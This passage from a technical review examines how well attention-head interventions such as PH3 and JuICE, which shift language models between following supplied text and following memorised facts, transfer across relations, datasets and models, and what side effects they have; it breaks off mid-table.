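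Jin and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that PH3 finds "universal memory and context heads" rather than relation-specific ones. Every relation they tested is geographical, and every prompt has the same layout: a false statement, a question and a space for the answer. A head that recalls places and their languages, but not companies or inventors, could do well on all of these prompts. They also used 200 development samples to choose how many heads to prune, without stating which relations the samples covered. If the samples included the new relations, those relations were held out when the heads were selected but were used to set the strength of the intervention.

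### Nineteen relations in one model

Zheng and Shi tested a much wider range of relations, but they studied contextual entrainment, in which an earlier answer in the prompt distracts the model. Their intervention makes the model rely less on the text, so the results show how well a set of heads transfers across relations, but not how much any intervention improves context faithfulness.

The 19 relations fall into four families: associations (such as capitals and the equipment used in a sport), attributes (such as colour and size), part-whole (such as wheels and cars) and taxonomy (such as a sparrow being a kind of bird). For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best reduced the distraction. They then tested the model on every relation with each set removed. They counted only the test prompts on which the distraction had a clear effect, 1,722 out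 of 2,280.

Their measure is the share of the damage that an intervention repairs. Let $M$ be the logit margin of the correct answer over the distracting one. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{heads removed}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{no distraction}}-M_{\text{distracted}}}.$$

Suppose the margin is 5 without the distracting sentence and 3 with it. If removing the heads raises the margin from 3 to 4.5, recovery is 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75. A value above 1 means that the correct answer's margin is larger than it was without the distracting sentence.

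Some relations are easier to repair than others, whichever heads are removed. To allow for this, Zheng and Shi also calculated a target-centred recovery, which subtracts the average recovery that all 19 sets of heads achieved on the relation being tested. The averages were as follows:

| Where the heads came from | Recovery | Target-centred recovery | Rise in margin (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same relation | 1.404 | +0.512 | 4.72 |
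| Another relation in the same family | 0.956 | +0.069 | 3.16 |
| A relation in a different family | 0.838 | −0.054 | 2.80 |

The negative value in the last row means that these heads did slightly worse than the average set on the same target, not that they did harm. Heads found on an unrelated relation still repaired 84% of the damage, about 60% of what heads found on the target relation achieved. When Zheng and Shi repeated the test in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding proportions were 55% and 62%. Removing 80 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the distraction slightly worse, so the transfer did not come simply from removing many heads.

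Heads found on one relation worked only slightly better on relations in the same family than on those in a different family, with an advantage of 0.123 on the target-centred scale (95% interval 0.003 to 0.236). Matching the exact relation helped far more. Zheng and Shi put relations about materials in both the attribute and the part-whole family, and this overlap would tend to shrink the difference between same-family and different-family results.

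The transfer is broad apparently because the separate searches found many of the same heads. Zheng and Shi also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. On average, 33 of the 80 heads it found were also among the 80 found on a single relation, whereas two random sets would share about six. They also report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets. This is weaker evidence of overlap, because about 63 of any 80 heads would appear at least once in 19 random sets of that size.

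Heads that appeared in many of the single-relation searches had a much larger effect than heads that rarely appeared. Removing the 80 most frequent heads gave a recovery of 1.350, while removing 80 rare ones gave 0.082. The set from the mixed search did best, at 1.464, slightly ahead of the 1.404 for sets tailored to each relation. But the mixed search used prompts from all the relations it was tested on, so its score shows that one set of heads can work for many known relations. For a relation not included in the search, the best guide is the 0.838 for heads from a different family.

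Changing the wording also weakened the effect, even when the relation stayed the same. Each relation had two templates, such as "The sparrow is a kind of bird" and "The sparrow is classified as a bird". When Zheng and Shi chose heads with one template and tested them with the other, recovery fell from 1.671 to 1.488 for associations and by nearly half, from 1.721 to 0.968, for taxonomy.

### Different heads, similar effects

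Zheng and Shi were responding to Niu and colleagues, who had studied the same phenomenon in the same model and concluded that the heads behind it are specific to each relation. Niu and colleagues searched separately on each of 15 relations and found a different set of heads for each one. Repeated searches on one relation gave broadly stable sets, so random variation in the search is unlikely to explain all the differences. They argued that PH3's division into memory heads and context heads, in which a head's role is a fixed property of the model, could not account for this.

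Each set of heads worked well on the relation it was found on. For capitals, the distracting sentence had reduced the correct answer's average margin from 10.76 to 7.69 logits, and removing 36 heads raised it to 13.20. The distracting answer's average rank among all possible next tokens fell from about 38 to about 1,290. These tests used new prompts, but on the same relation as the search.

Comparing lists of heads is a poor test of transfer, however, because two lists can differ in most of their members and still both work on a third relation if the heads they share have large effects. To estimate those effects, Zheng and Shi formed three separate groups of heads for each relation, one shared across relations, one specific to the family and one specific to the relation. They removed the groups in different combinations and fitted an additive model to the results. Removing the shared group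 raised the margin by about 2.9 logits, compared with 1.0 for the family group and 1.2 for the relation group. These are rough averages, since the model explained 57% of the variation, but they show how Niu and colleagues could find a different list for every relation while Zheng and Shi found substantial transfer between relations.

The settings of the two searches may have made the disagreement look larger. Both searches penalise the number of heads removed, but Niu and colleagues set the penalty weight to 1.0, while Zheng and Shi set it to 0.025 and then always took the top 80 heads. A heavier penalty discards heads that help only a little on the relation being searched, even if they help on many others. Shorter lists can also share fewer heads.

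In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of general and specific heads. They studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence, such as a pronoun that needs the right gender in German. They made individual heads put almost all their attention on the relevant earlier word and checked whether the model chose the right translation more often. A few heads helped across several language pairs and grammatical problems. The helpful heads for auxiliary verbs were largely the same across target languages, but the overlap was much smaller for gender. Unlike the interventions of Niu and colleagues, these make a model use its context more, but the sentences contain no conflict with memorised facts.

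### Two heads, many subjects

The least successful transfers involve very few heads. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". In GPT-2 small, increasing two heads' attention to the false answer fivefold raised the share of memorised answers from 4% to about 50%.

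That average hid large differences between subject areas. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, sorted the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts by subject area and repeated the intervention in each. After the intervention, the model gave the memorised answer more often than the false one in only three areas: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Vehicles and computers made up more than half the dataset, so the average mainly reflected areas where the intervention worked.

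Dotsinski and colleagues traced the pattern to the names of products. Nearly all the prompts about vehicles and computers asked which company made a product, and the product's name often began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can complete such a prompt without recalling any facts about the product. Prompts about the arts tended to ask for a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, which the name does not reveal.

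*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a separate replication, measured this effect by dividing the GPT-2 prompts according to whether the subject's name contained the correct answer. With the attention multiplied by ten, the strength that worked best overall, the model answered correctly in 71% of prompts where the name contained the answer and 23% of those where it didn't. In the latter group, 45% of answers matched neither the fact nor the false statement. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where the intervention raised correct answers from about 30% to about 40% when the name didn't contain the answer.

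Some of the failures may be due to gaps in the model's knowledge rather than to the heads. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, even without any false statement. Such gaps may be more common in some subject areas than in others. They also tried a second dataset, MQuAKE, from which they kept only facts that the model knew. The intervention again worked best on computers and did little in most other areas. But only 228 prompts remained after filtering, and the result for computers is based on nine of them.

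Both replications tested whether the effect depended on the wording of the prompt. Campregher and colleagues varied the form of both the false statement and the incomplete sentence, and the intervention raised the number of correct answers in every combination. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the opening word "Redefine". The intervention raised correct answers from 6% to 50% with "Validate", but only from 2% to 31% with "Review". Rephrasing the incomplete sentence as a question had a larger effect than any change of opening word. It produced correct answers in 49.8% of prompts without any change to the heads, about as many as the intervention achieved with the original wording.

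### What the heads were doing

Campregher and colleagues also tested whether these heads recall facts. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that the text and the model's memory agreed. If the heads promoted remembered facts, or suppressed only false statements, strengthening the heads should not have reduced accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell steadily as the strength increased. When they multiplied the attention by ten, both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia's wrong answers were mostly words such as "the" or "also".

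The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general. When the text is false, this helps the memorised answer by weakening the copied one, so the heads look like memory heads. Whether the model then answers correctly depends on whether it has another way to reach the answer, such as a company's name at the start of a product's name. That explains why the same two heads could work well on cars and badly on films. It also means that measuring a head's effect when the text conflicts with memory does not establish what the head does elsewhere.

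Other heads favoured the text for some types of answer and the model's memory for others. Campregher and colleagues compared prompts whose answers were places, languages or organisations. In GPT-2, each of the most influential heads favoured the same source for every type of answer, though its strength varied. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 favoured the text when the answer was a place and memory when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a ranking based on that average would miss it. A ranking based only on places would label it a context head, but strengthening it to make the model follow documents would have the opposite effect when the answer was a language.

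The type of answer is at most one of several influences on how well heads transfer between relations. In GPT-2, it mattered much more than the type of subject, which might suggest that heads chosen on capitals should transfer best to other questions about places. PH3's results fit that prediction only in part. When the goal was to follow the text, transfer worked better for the country of a city than for official languages, but when the goal was to follow memory, it worked much better for official languages than for either countries or continents.

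Changing many heads gives some protection against such quirks. In Zheng and Shi's mixed search, removing the top 20 heads gave a recovery of only 0.207, while removing 80 gave 1.464. PH3 also prunes dozens of heads. A set of that size can include several heads that work on a new relation, even if others do nothing there. With one or two heads, a mismatch removes most of the effect. This difference could explain why PH3 transferred widely despite the failures on CounterFact, but it may not be the whole explanation, because PH3's relations were all geographical and CounterFact also covers other subjects.

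Intervening on only a few heads may also be a poor choice in newer models. When Dotsinski and colleagues looked for similar specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they found only one that clearly favoured the text, while several supported the memorised answer. Switching off the head that favoured the text, or strengthening the two that contributed most to the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the model divides the work among more heads or whether their method of measuring heads works poorly on it.

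### Moving a head's output to another prompt

PH3 and similar methods change the same heads in a new prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) used a stricter test, copying a head's output from one prompt into another and checking whether this also transferred the requested computation. The test used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, and included no knowledge conflicts.

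One case involved adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B:

1. Quirke removed five heads. This lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which is equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486.
2. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' outputs.
3. Restoring the normal output of the most important head, at the positions of the prompt's own tokens, repaired 82% of the damage.
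4. Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the answer to the addition rose by 1.209.

In the fourth result, which looks like a successful transfer of "addition", the head's output carried something general about its original prompt, not the instruction to add. Copying the output from another subtraction prompt also raised the same answer, by 1.338. Eight heads or groups of heads passed the earlier checks and showed this kind of repair, but none transferred its computation cleanly.

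Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. A failed transfer also does not prove that the heads contain nothing portable. Quirke checked the method by adding a vector, already known to encode a task, to Qwen's internal state. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The method may therefore miss signals that are too weak to override an instruction.

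PH3 could succeed on new relations even if what each head outputs depends on the question. Suppose a head adds support for "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France and for "Portuguese" when it is about the language of Brazil. Pruning the head would weaken the memorised answer in both cases, so the intervention would transfer. But copying the head's output from the first prompt into the second would add support for "Paris", which doesn't answer the second question.

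Pruning and scaling require only the position of a useful head, and there is fairly good evidence that positions carry over, at least for large sets of heads. A method that recorded a head's output on one fact and added it to prompts about other facts would require the output to carry over too, and Quirke's results give reason to doubt that it would. JuICE also stores outputs, but it avoids this problem by reusing them only on the prompt that produced them.

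## Do the gains survive other kinds of conflict and realistic documents?

PH3's large gains on single false sentences did not carry over to Wikipedia passages with a changed answer, and its results on real web evidence varied widely between models. Most of the evidence on PH3 comes from CUB, which tests it on one-sentence facts, encyclopedia passages and web evidence. JuICE handled more kinds of conflict, but it gained much less on tasks other than the one used to select its heads.

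### From one sentence to a web page

Hagström and colleagues built CUB from three datasets and included three kinds of text in each. A gold text supports the correct answer, a conflicting text supports a different answer, and an irrelevant text does not help answer the question.

CounterFact has the simplest texts, averaging 46 characters, such as "Fact: Athens, the capital city of Greece." In CUB's version, 80% of the facts are about capitals, so a good result there is close to a repeat of Jin and colleagues' tests on capitals.

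Natural Questions uses real Wikipedia passages, which average 1,810 characters and often contain leftover web page code. The documents are realistic, but the conflicts are still made by substitution. Hagström and colleagues replaced the answer and left the rest of the passage alone, for example changing the founding year of the Lupus Foundation of America from 1977 to 1967. They replaced dates with random ones and other answers with plausible wrong ones suggested by a language model. A manual check of 200 altered passages found about 90% of them adequate.

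DRUID is a fact-checking dataset of real claims paired with evidence from the web, averaging 700 characters. The model must say whether a claim is true or false, or answer "None" if the evidence does not settle it. Nobody edited these texts to create a conflict.

For PH3, Hagström and colleagues ranked heads on CounterFact alone, then used each dataset's validation split to choose the number and kind of heads to prune. Each split has only 66 conflicting texts, so changing one answer from wrong to right raises the validation score by 1.5 percentage points.

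CUB supplies one text at a time, and none is very long. It doesn't test cases where two retrieved pages disagree, or where a fact has changed and both old and new documents exist. Hagström and colleagues use swapped answers to imitate such updates.

### PH3's results on conflicting texts

PH3 has a context mode, meant to make a model follow the text, and a memory mode, meant to do the opposite. The table shows the percentage of answers that match the conflicting text before and after pruning in context mode.

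| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4 → 99.4 | 37.6 → 36.4 | 7.3 → 11.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.5 → 89.7 | 43.9 → 46.3 | 9.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 → 99.0 | 41.1 → 40.9 | 11.6 → 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 31.7 → 42.5 | 62.8 → 59.9 | 70.3 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 → 96.3 | 65.6 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 25.9 → 84.0 | 65.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 54.7 |
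| Average change | +35.2 | −0.8 | +8.5 |

All six models improved on CounterFact, but only Pythia improved on Natural Questions, by 2.4 points. The average gain on DRUID was 8.5 points, but two models gained more than 25 points each, while the other four changed by less than six points in either direction.

PH3 also had less to fix on Natural Questions. On CounterFact, the six unmodified models followed 99.0% of gold texts on average but only 49.9% of conflicting ones, a drop of about 49 points when the text contradicted the model's memory. On Natural Questions the figures were 59.6% and 52.7%, a drop of only seven points. Most of the missed answers on Natural Questions must have causes other than conflict with memory, since the models missed nearly as many when the passage was true. For example, a model might fail to find the answer in a long passage or begin its reply with a different word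 from the expected one, and pruning memory heads would not solve either problem.

Many of the Natural Questions items may not involve a knowledge conflict, because Hagström and colleagues did not restrict the dataset to facts the models knew. They measured the strength of a model's memory as the probability it assigned to its top answer when given no text. On CounterFact, models tended to use conflicting texts less when their memory was stronger (a rank correlation of −0.44). On Natural Questions, the correlation was close to zero (0.09).

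Even so, PH3 recovered none of the seven points. Another score is the share of answers to conflicting texts that match the true answer instead of the altered one. On CounterFact, pruning cut this share from 38.5% to 8.7%, averaged over the six models. On Natural Questions, it was 13.0% before pruning and 13.3% after. The Natural Questions figures may be slightly too high because the scoring accepts any word of the true answer, but they give no sign that pruning weakened the models' memory.

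Differences in the prompts complicate the comparison. The standard prompts for Natural Questions and DRUID contained instructions and worked examples, but the CounterFact prompts for most of these models did not. Some of PH3's gain on CounterFact may therefore only have made up for a poor prompt.

Models may also resist a bare false sentence more than a false detail in a longer passage. In a separate test, Hagström and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models whether each text was relevant to the question and told them not to judge its accuracy. Three Qwen models accepted fewer than a quarter of the conflicting CounterFact sentences as relevant, but more than three quarters of the conflicting Natural Questions passages. These models often rejected a sentence because it was false. GPT-4.1 did not show this pattern, accepting about 82% of the sentences and 83% of the passages.

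### What "conflicting" means in DRUID

Most conflicting texts in DRUID do not support a rival answer. Hagström and colleagues' counts fit a rule in which relevant evidence is gold if it agrees with the fact-checkers' verdict and conflicting otherwise. Of the 2,479 conflicting texts in the validation and test data, 2,077 (84%) are insufficient to settle the claim, and the expected answer for these is "None".

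One claim is that WikiLeaks published the first list of people holding black money in Swiss banks. The evidence is a 57-character fragment that mentions an attached file. Fact-checkers rated the claim false, but the fragment cannot show that, so answering "None" is scored as correct. This tests whether the model can abstain, which is useful in a retrieval system but different from copying "Rome" from a sentence about France.

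Some of the labels are debatable. One claim is that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. According to the evidence, such cancers should become less common as vaccinated adolescents grow up, but the label is "conflicting" and the expected answer is "None". A Qwen 7B model that answered "False" scored zero, although its answer was correct and arguably supported by the text.

The large gain in Qwen2.5 7B came mostly from answers that had agreed with the fact-checkers. Pruning raised the share of answers matching the text from 23.6% to 50.1% and lowered the share matching the fact-checkers' verdict from 57.6% to 30.5%. Since about three quarters of the claims in this group are false, the model had presumably been answering "False" from memory or habit and now answered "None" more often. This makes the model more faithful to the context but less likely to reject a false claim.

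A model can also score high by answering "None" to everything, which would give it about 84% on these texts. PH3's memory mode raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on conflicting texts from 57.1% to 81.4%, while the context mode slightly lowered it. But in memory mode the model gave almost no correct answers on gold texts, so it was apparently answering "None" nearly every time.

### Head labels that reverse on new data

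PH3's context mode should prune memory heads. It did so on CounterFact, but on the other datasets tuning often led it to prune heads that PH3 had labelled context heads. The table shows how many heads the context mode pruned in five of the models, and how PH3 had labelled them.

| Model | CounterFact | Natural Questions | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 15 memory | 12 memory | 7 context |
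| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 memory | 6 memory | 10 context |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 3 memory | 1 context | 5 context |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 memory | 1 context | 2 memory |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13 memory | 5 context | 3 context |

In five of the six models, the CounterFact settings prune memory heads, but seven of the ten settings for Natural Questions and DRUID prune context heads. In the sixth model, GPT-2 XL, the settings for CounterFact and Natural Questions prune both kinds.

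Tuning sometimes selected the same edit for opposite purposes. For Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, it selected pruning head 1 in layer 19 as the memory mode for CounterFact and as the context mode for Natural Questions. Pruning this head reduced the use of conflicting texts on both datasets, from 31.7% to 11.5% on CounterFact and from 62.8% to 59.9% on Natural Questions. The edit selected as the context mode therefore favoured memory on Natural Questions too, though less than on CounterFact.

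The result was similar in Qwen2.5 7B. Its context mode for Natural Questions pruned one context head, which lowered the use of conflicting texts by 2.0 points. Its memory mode pruned that head and two others, which lowered it by 6.1 points.

Chance may explain some of these choices. With only 66 conflicting texts and many settings to compare, a useless or mildly harmful setting can score highest on the validation data by a few answers. This is plausible for the context mode on Natural Questions, where none of the chosen settings changed the test score on conflicting texts by more than three points.

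The largest changes on DRUID are unlikely to be due to chance, because its test set has about 2,400 conflicting texts. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, pruning ten context heads raised the score from 11.6% to 40.4%. Pruning six memory heads in the same model lowered it to 1.4%, the opposite of what one would expect from their label. Those six heads were also the context mode for Natural Questions, where pruning them changed almost nothing.

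The reversal makes some sense if PH3's context heads mainly copy words from the text. Copying produces the expected answer on CounterFact, but the expected answer on DRUID is usually "None", which the evidence does not contain, so a copying head may not help or may interfere. Hagström and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Context heads and memory heads also overlapped in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, where two heads ranked in the top five for both. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that one head can support either context or memory, depending on the prompt.

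Pruning memory heads identified on CounterFact may not increase context use on another dataset and could even reduce it, so a user would have to check the effect on labelled examples from the new setting. Pruning heads from the CounterFact lists did work on DRUID in one case, Qwen2.5 7B, where removing two of the seven memory heads produced the gain of 26.5 points. But those two heads were chosen by tuning on labelled DRUID examples. On Natural Questions, even this kind of tuning did not produce a gain on average.

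### JuICE across three kinds of conflict

JuICE was designed to avoid heads whose effect reverses. Li and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets and six open models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Six of the datasets measure whether a model can give a memorised fact despite a false text, which is the opposite of context faithfulness. Each has prompts with no conflict, with a substitution conflict and with a coherent conflict. Averaged over the six models and six datasets, accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

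| | No conflict | Substitution conflict | Coherent conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 73.1 | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| PH3 | 70.0 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| JuICE | 75.9 | 74.1 | 70.2 |

With a coherent passage in the prompt, the unmodified models almost never gave the true answer. JuICE brought them close to the accuracy they had without any false text. It beat PH3 by 11 points on substitution conflicts and by 30 on coherent ones. The lead on substitution conflicts came mostly from Gemma and Phi-2, and PH3 was slightly ahead in OLMo. On coherent conflicts, JuICE led in all six models, though by only 4 points in OLMo.

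However, JuICE selects its heads on prompts of all three kinds of conflict, so none of the three was held out. The results show that some heads can help with all three, but they don't show that heads chosen on single sentences also work on passages. The comparison may also be unfair to PH3, since Li and colleagues may have pruned far fewer heads than the original method does.

The passages are also less varied than real documents. GPT-4o wrote a template for each relation, and Li and colleagues filled in the names. A passage about Amazon and Tokyo therefore has the same wording as one about any other company and city.

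Li and colleagues later repeated the test in three models with several templates for each kind of conflict, using wording such as "According to the textbook". JuICE's average accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.3% on substitution conflicts and from 80.4% to 72.6% on coherent ones. The unmodified models scored below 3% on both. Li and colleagues call the method highly robust to rewording, but a loss of eight to ten points is not negligible.

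Li and colleagues chose the heads using only prompts about capitals, so the relations in the next table were all held out. The table gives accuracy on coherent conflicts for each relation, averaged over the six models. The second column gives the unmodified models' accuracy without any false text, as a rough guide to how many of the facts they learned in training.

| Relation | Unmodified, no conflict | PH3, coherent conflict | JuICE, coherent conflict |
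|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 93.0 | 74.6 | 94.0 |
| Official language | 95.5 | 71.8 | 90.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 83.8 | 23.7 | 71.9 |
| Author of a book | 56.8 | 27.8 | 73.1 |
| Company headquarters | 63.3 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Company founder | 46.2 | 21.0 | 40.6 |

PH3 transferred from capitals to official languages, as it had for Jin and colleagues, but did poorly on the other four relations. The gap remains without Phi-2, on which PH3 scored zero for every relation. Across the other models, PH3 averages 86% on official languages but between 25% and 33% on sports, books and companies. Its success on other geographical relations was therefore a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere, at least when the false text is a persuasive passage.

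JuICE transferred much better, but not in every case. For company headquarters in Phi-2, it reached 23.3% on substitution conflicts and only 2.1% on coherent ones, while the unmodified model scored 36.2% without a conflict. For athletes in OLMo, it reached 48.3% on coherent conflicts, compared with 84.8% for the unmodified model without a conflict.

JuICE also raised average accuracy slightly on prompts without conflict, which Li and colleagues describe as improved factuality. Most of the gain came from two models on the book authors dataset, where accuracy rose from 6.3% to 56.2% in StableLM and from 55.6% to 86.5% in Llama 3. StableLM's low initial score may reflect trouble with the form of the prompt as well as missing knowledge.

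### JuICE when the goal is to follow the text

The other five datasets measure context faithfulness. Four come from MemoTrap, a collection of tasks in which an instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase. In the Proverb Ending task, for example, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in "early" and begins with "Better late than", so the model must write "early" instead of the usual "never". The fifth, NQ-Swap, contains Natural Questions passages with the answer replaced, much like CUB's version.

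Li and colleagues chose the heads on Proverb Ending and used them on all five tasks. Accuracy, averaged over the six models, was as follows:

| Task | Unmodified | PH3 | JuICE | JuICE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb Ending | 27.9 | 51.3 | 66.5 | 38.6 |
| Hate Speech Ending | 66.3 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 18.8 |
| NQ-Swap | 22.3 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 13.3 |
| History of Science QA | 40.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
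| Proverb Translation | 51.3 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 7.6 |

JuICE gained 39 points on Proverb Ending, the task used to choose its heads, and an average of 13 on the other four tasks. PH3 gained 23 points on Proverb Ending and an average of 8 on the others. JuICE's lead over PH3 also shrank, from 15 points to 5. Averages over all five tasks hide these drops because they include Proverb Ending.

NQ-Swap is the only one of the five datasets whose task resembles a retrieval system answering from a document. JuICE's gain on it ranged from 2.6 points in StableLM to 25.0 in LLaMA2-7B. Even after the intervention, the six models gave the passage's answer only about a third of the time.

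PH3 gained 9 points on NQ-Swap but failed on Natural Questions in CUB. The tests differ in several ways, including the models, the data used to find the heads and the scoring, since Li and colleagues required an exact match on NQ-Swap. Their unmodified models also had more room to improve, starting from 22.3% against 52.7% in CUB. The gain varied by model and was 23.7 points in LLaMA2-7B but almost nothing in Phi-2 and StableLM. PH3 can evidently help some models with altered Wikipedia passages, but a new user cannot reliably predict which ones.

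In both benchmarks, the model should copy a single altered answer. Li and colleagues point out that real documents are often only partly irrelevant, and that the remembered answer and the answer in the text may differ less clearly. They leave both cases to later work.

### Conflicts between two memorised facts

A model can also learn two contradictory facts in training, which creates a conflict without any supplied text. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used JuICE on such cases. Their tests compare the same interventions on invented and real facts, though they don't measure context faithfulness.

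For the invented facts, Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as the university they attended. For the real facts, they used passages from DynamicQA, a question-answering dataset that includes disputed facts and facts that change over time. They swapped in false answers to create contradictions, so the subjects were real but the conflicts were artificial. They then trained four models further on each collection, including both versions of each contradicted fact.

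When a model gave one answer, the researchers tried to make it give the other. For each question, they identified the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. JuICE strengthened the heads for the desired answer, while zero ablation removed the heads for the unwanted one. They also repeated both interventions excluding heads that contributed strongly to both answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to the desired one, averaged over the four models.

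| Intervention | Fictional people | Real subjects |
|---|---|---|
| JuICE, 30 heads | 93 | 63 |
| JuICE, without shared heads | 98 | 73 |
| Zero ablation, 30 heads | 49 | 44 |
| Zero ablation, without shared heads | 83 | 38 |

With 30 heads, JuICE changed 84% to 99% of answers about fictional people, depending on the model, but only 48% to 78% of answers about real subjects. Leaving out the shared heads made zero ablation much more effective on fictional people and slightly less effective on real subjects. This filtering left an average of 10.5 heads for a fictional person and 7.0 for a real subject. Pham and colleagues suggest that real names and answers already appeared in many places in the original training data, so fewer heads were devoted to just one of the competing facts.

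Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Pham and colleagues checked only the first token of answers about fictional people but the full answer for real subjects, which is a stricter test.

These success rates also depend on choosing new heads for every question, which requires knowing both possible answers in advance. Pham and colleagues looked for a reusable set by collecting the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. To test these heads, they replaced the heads' outputs with those of a twin model trained without the contradictions. With 30 heads chosen separately for each question, this replacement changed 85% of answers about fictional people and 49% of answers about real subjects. With the shared heads, it changed 34% and 16%. Part of the drop is probably due to the smaller size of the shared sets, which had 5 to 27 heads, especially in GPT-2 XL,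 where only five heads qualified.

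## What else does the model lose?

The best-documented side effect of head pruning is that models become worse at ignoring irrelevant text. On CounterFact, this loss was almost as large as the gain on conflicting sentences. Less is known about the effects on closed-book accuracy, fluency and general ability, because most tests score only short answers to questions that come with a text.

### Answers that match neither source

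Jin and colleagues do not report the share of answers that match neither the text nor the memorised fact, but subtracting the two usage rates from 100% gives it. Before pruning, this share was at most 1.1% for each of the eight models on every dataset. The table shows the average change across the eight models, in percentage points, for each of the three kinds of answer when PH3 pruned heads to strengthen context use.

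| Dataset | Memorised answers | Answers in the text | Other answers | Highest share of other answers after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, single sentence | −41.9 | +38.5 | +3.4 | 11.6% (Pythia-6.9B) |
| Capitals, passage | −41.1 | +29.6 | +11.5 | 35.6% (Pythia-6.9B) |
| Country of a city | −27.9 | +25.1 | +2.8 | 10.6% (OPT-1.3B) |
| Official language | −18.6 | +13.9 | +4.6 | 13.6% (Pythia-6.9B) |
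| Continent of a country | −19.7 | +8.0 | +11.7 | 54.3% (OPT-1.3B) |

The head scores came from single sentences about capitals. In that setting, faithful answers rose by 92% as much as memorised answers fell. On continents, they rose by only 40% as much, and answers that were neither faithful nor memorised made up the difference.

OPT-1.3B, whose context use nearly halved, accounts for more than half of the other answers on continents. Only 19.2% of its answers had come from memory before pruning, so most of the damage, at least 35 of the 54 points, must be on questions that the model had already answered faithfully.

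This damage is avoidable, since LLaMA2-7B's context use rose from 69.1% to 99.4% on the same dataset while only 0.1% of its answers matched neither source. For LLaMA2-13B, the share of answers matching neither source was zero on four of the five datasets and 1.7% on the fifth. For Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large, it was above 5% on all five.

Some of the damage may affect how a model begins its answer rather than what it can read or recall. When Jin and colleagues combined pruning with an instruction to answer from the context, OPT-1.3B's other answers on continents fell from 54.3% to 5.4%. A model that could no longer find or name the continent would not have recovered so easily. Averaged over the eight models, other answers fell from 11.9% to 3.8% on continents and from 11.6% to 6.7% on passages about capitals. In GPT-2 XL, however, the instruction raised other answers on continents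 from 5.6% to 15.3%.

The same subtraction gives a more favourable result for PH3 in CUB. On the conflicting sentences in CounterFact, the share of answers matching neither the text nor the true fact fell from 11.6% to 6.2%, averaged over six models. It fell from 32.1% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct but rose from 13.8% to 21.6% in Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. Hagström and colleagues checked only the first token and chose the number of heads on CounterFact, both of which make a low figure easier to reach.

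Li and colleagues report only accuracy for JuICE, so when it fails, readers cannot tell whether the model gave the answer from the unwanted source or an answer unrelated to either source.

### Distraction by irrelevant text

An irrelevant sentence should leave the model's answer unchanged. In CUB, each irrelevant CounterFact text is a fact about something other than the subject of the question. The table compares the six models before and after pruning in context mode. The second column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that follow a conflicting text. The other two columns give, for irrelevant texts, the percentage of answers that match the model's closed-book answer and the percentage that are factually correct.

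| Model | Follows conflicting text | Keeps own answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | +3.0 | 81.0 → 44.8 | 69.7 → 29.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +33.2 | 91.5 → 62.4 | 91.4 → 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +45.9 | 80.0 → 62.5 | 74.2 → 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | +10.8 | 86.2 → 59.8 | 79.6 → 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +60.3 | 79.0 → 16.7 | 72.6 → 6.0 |
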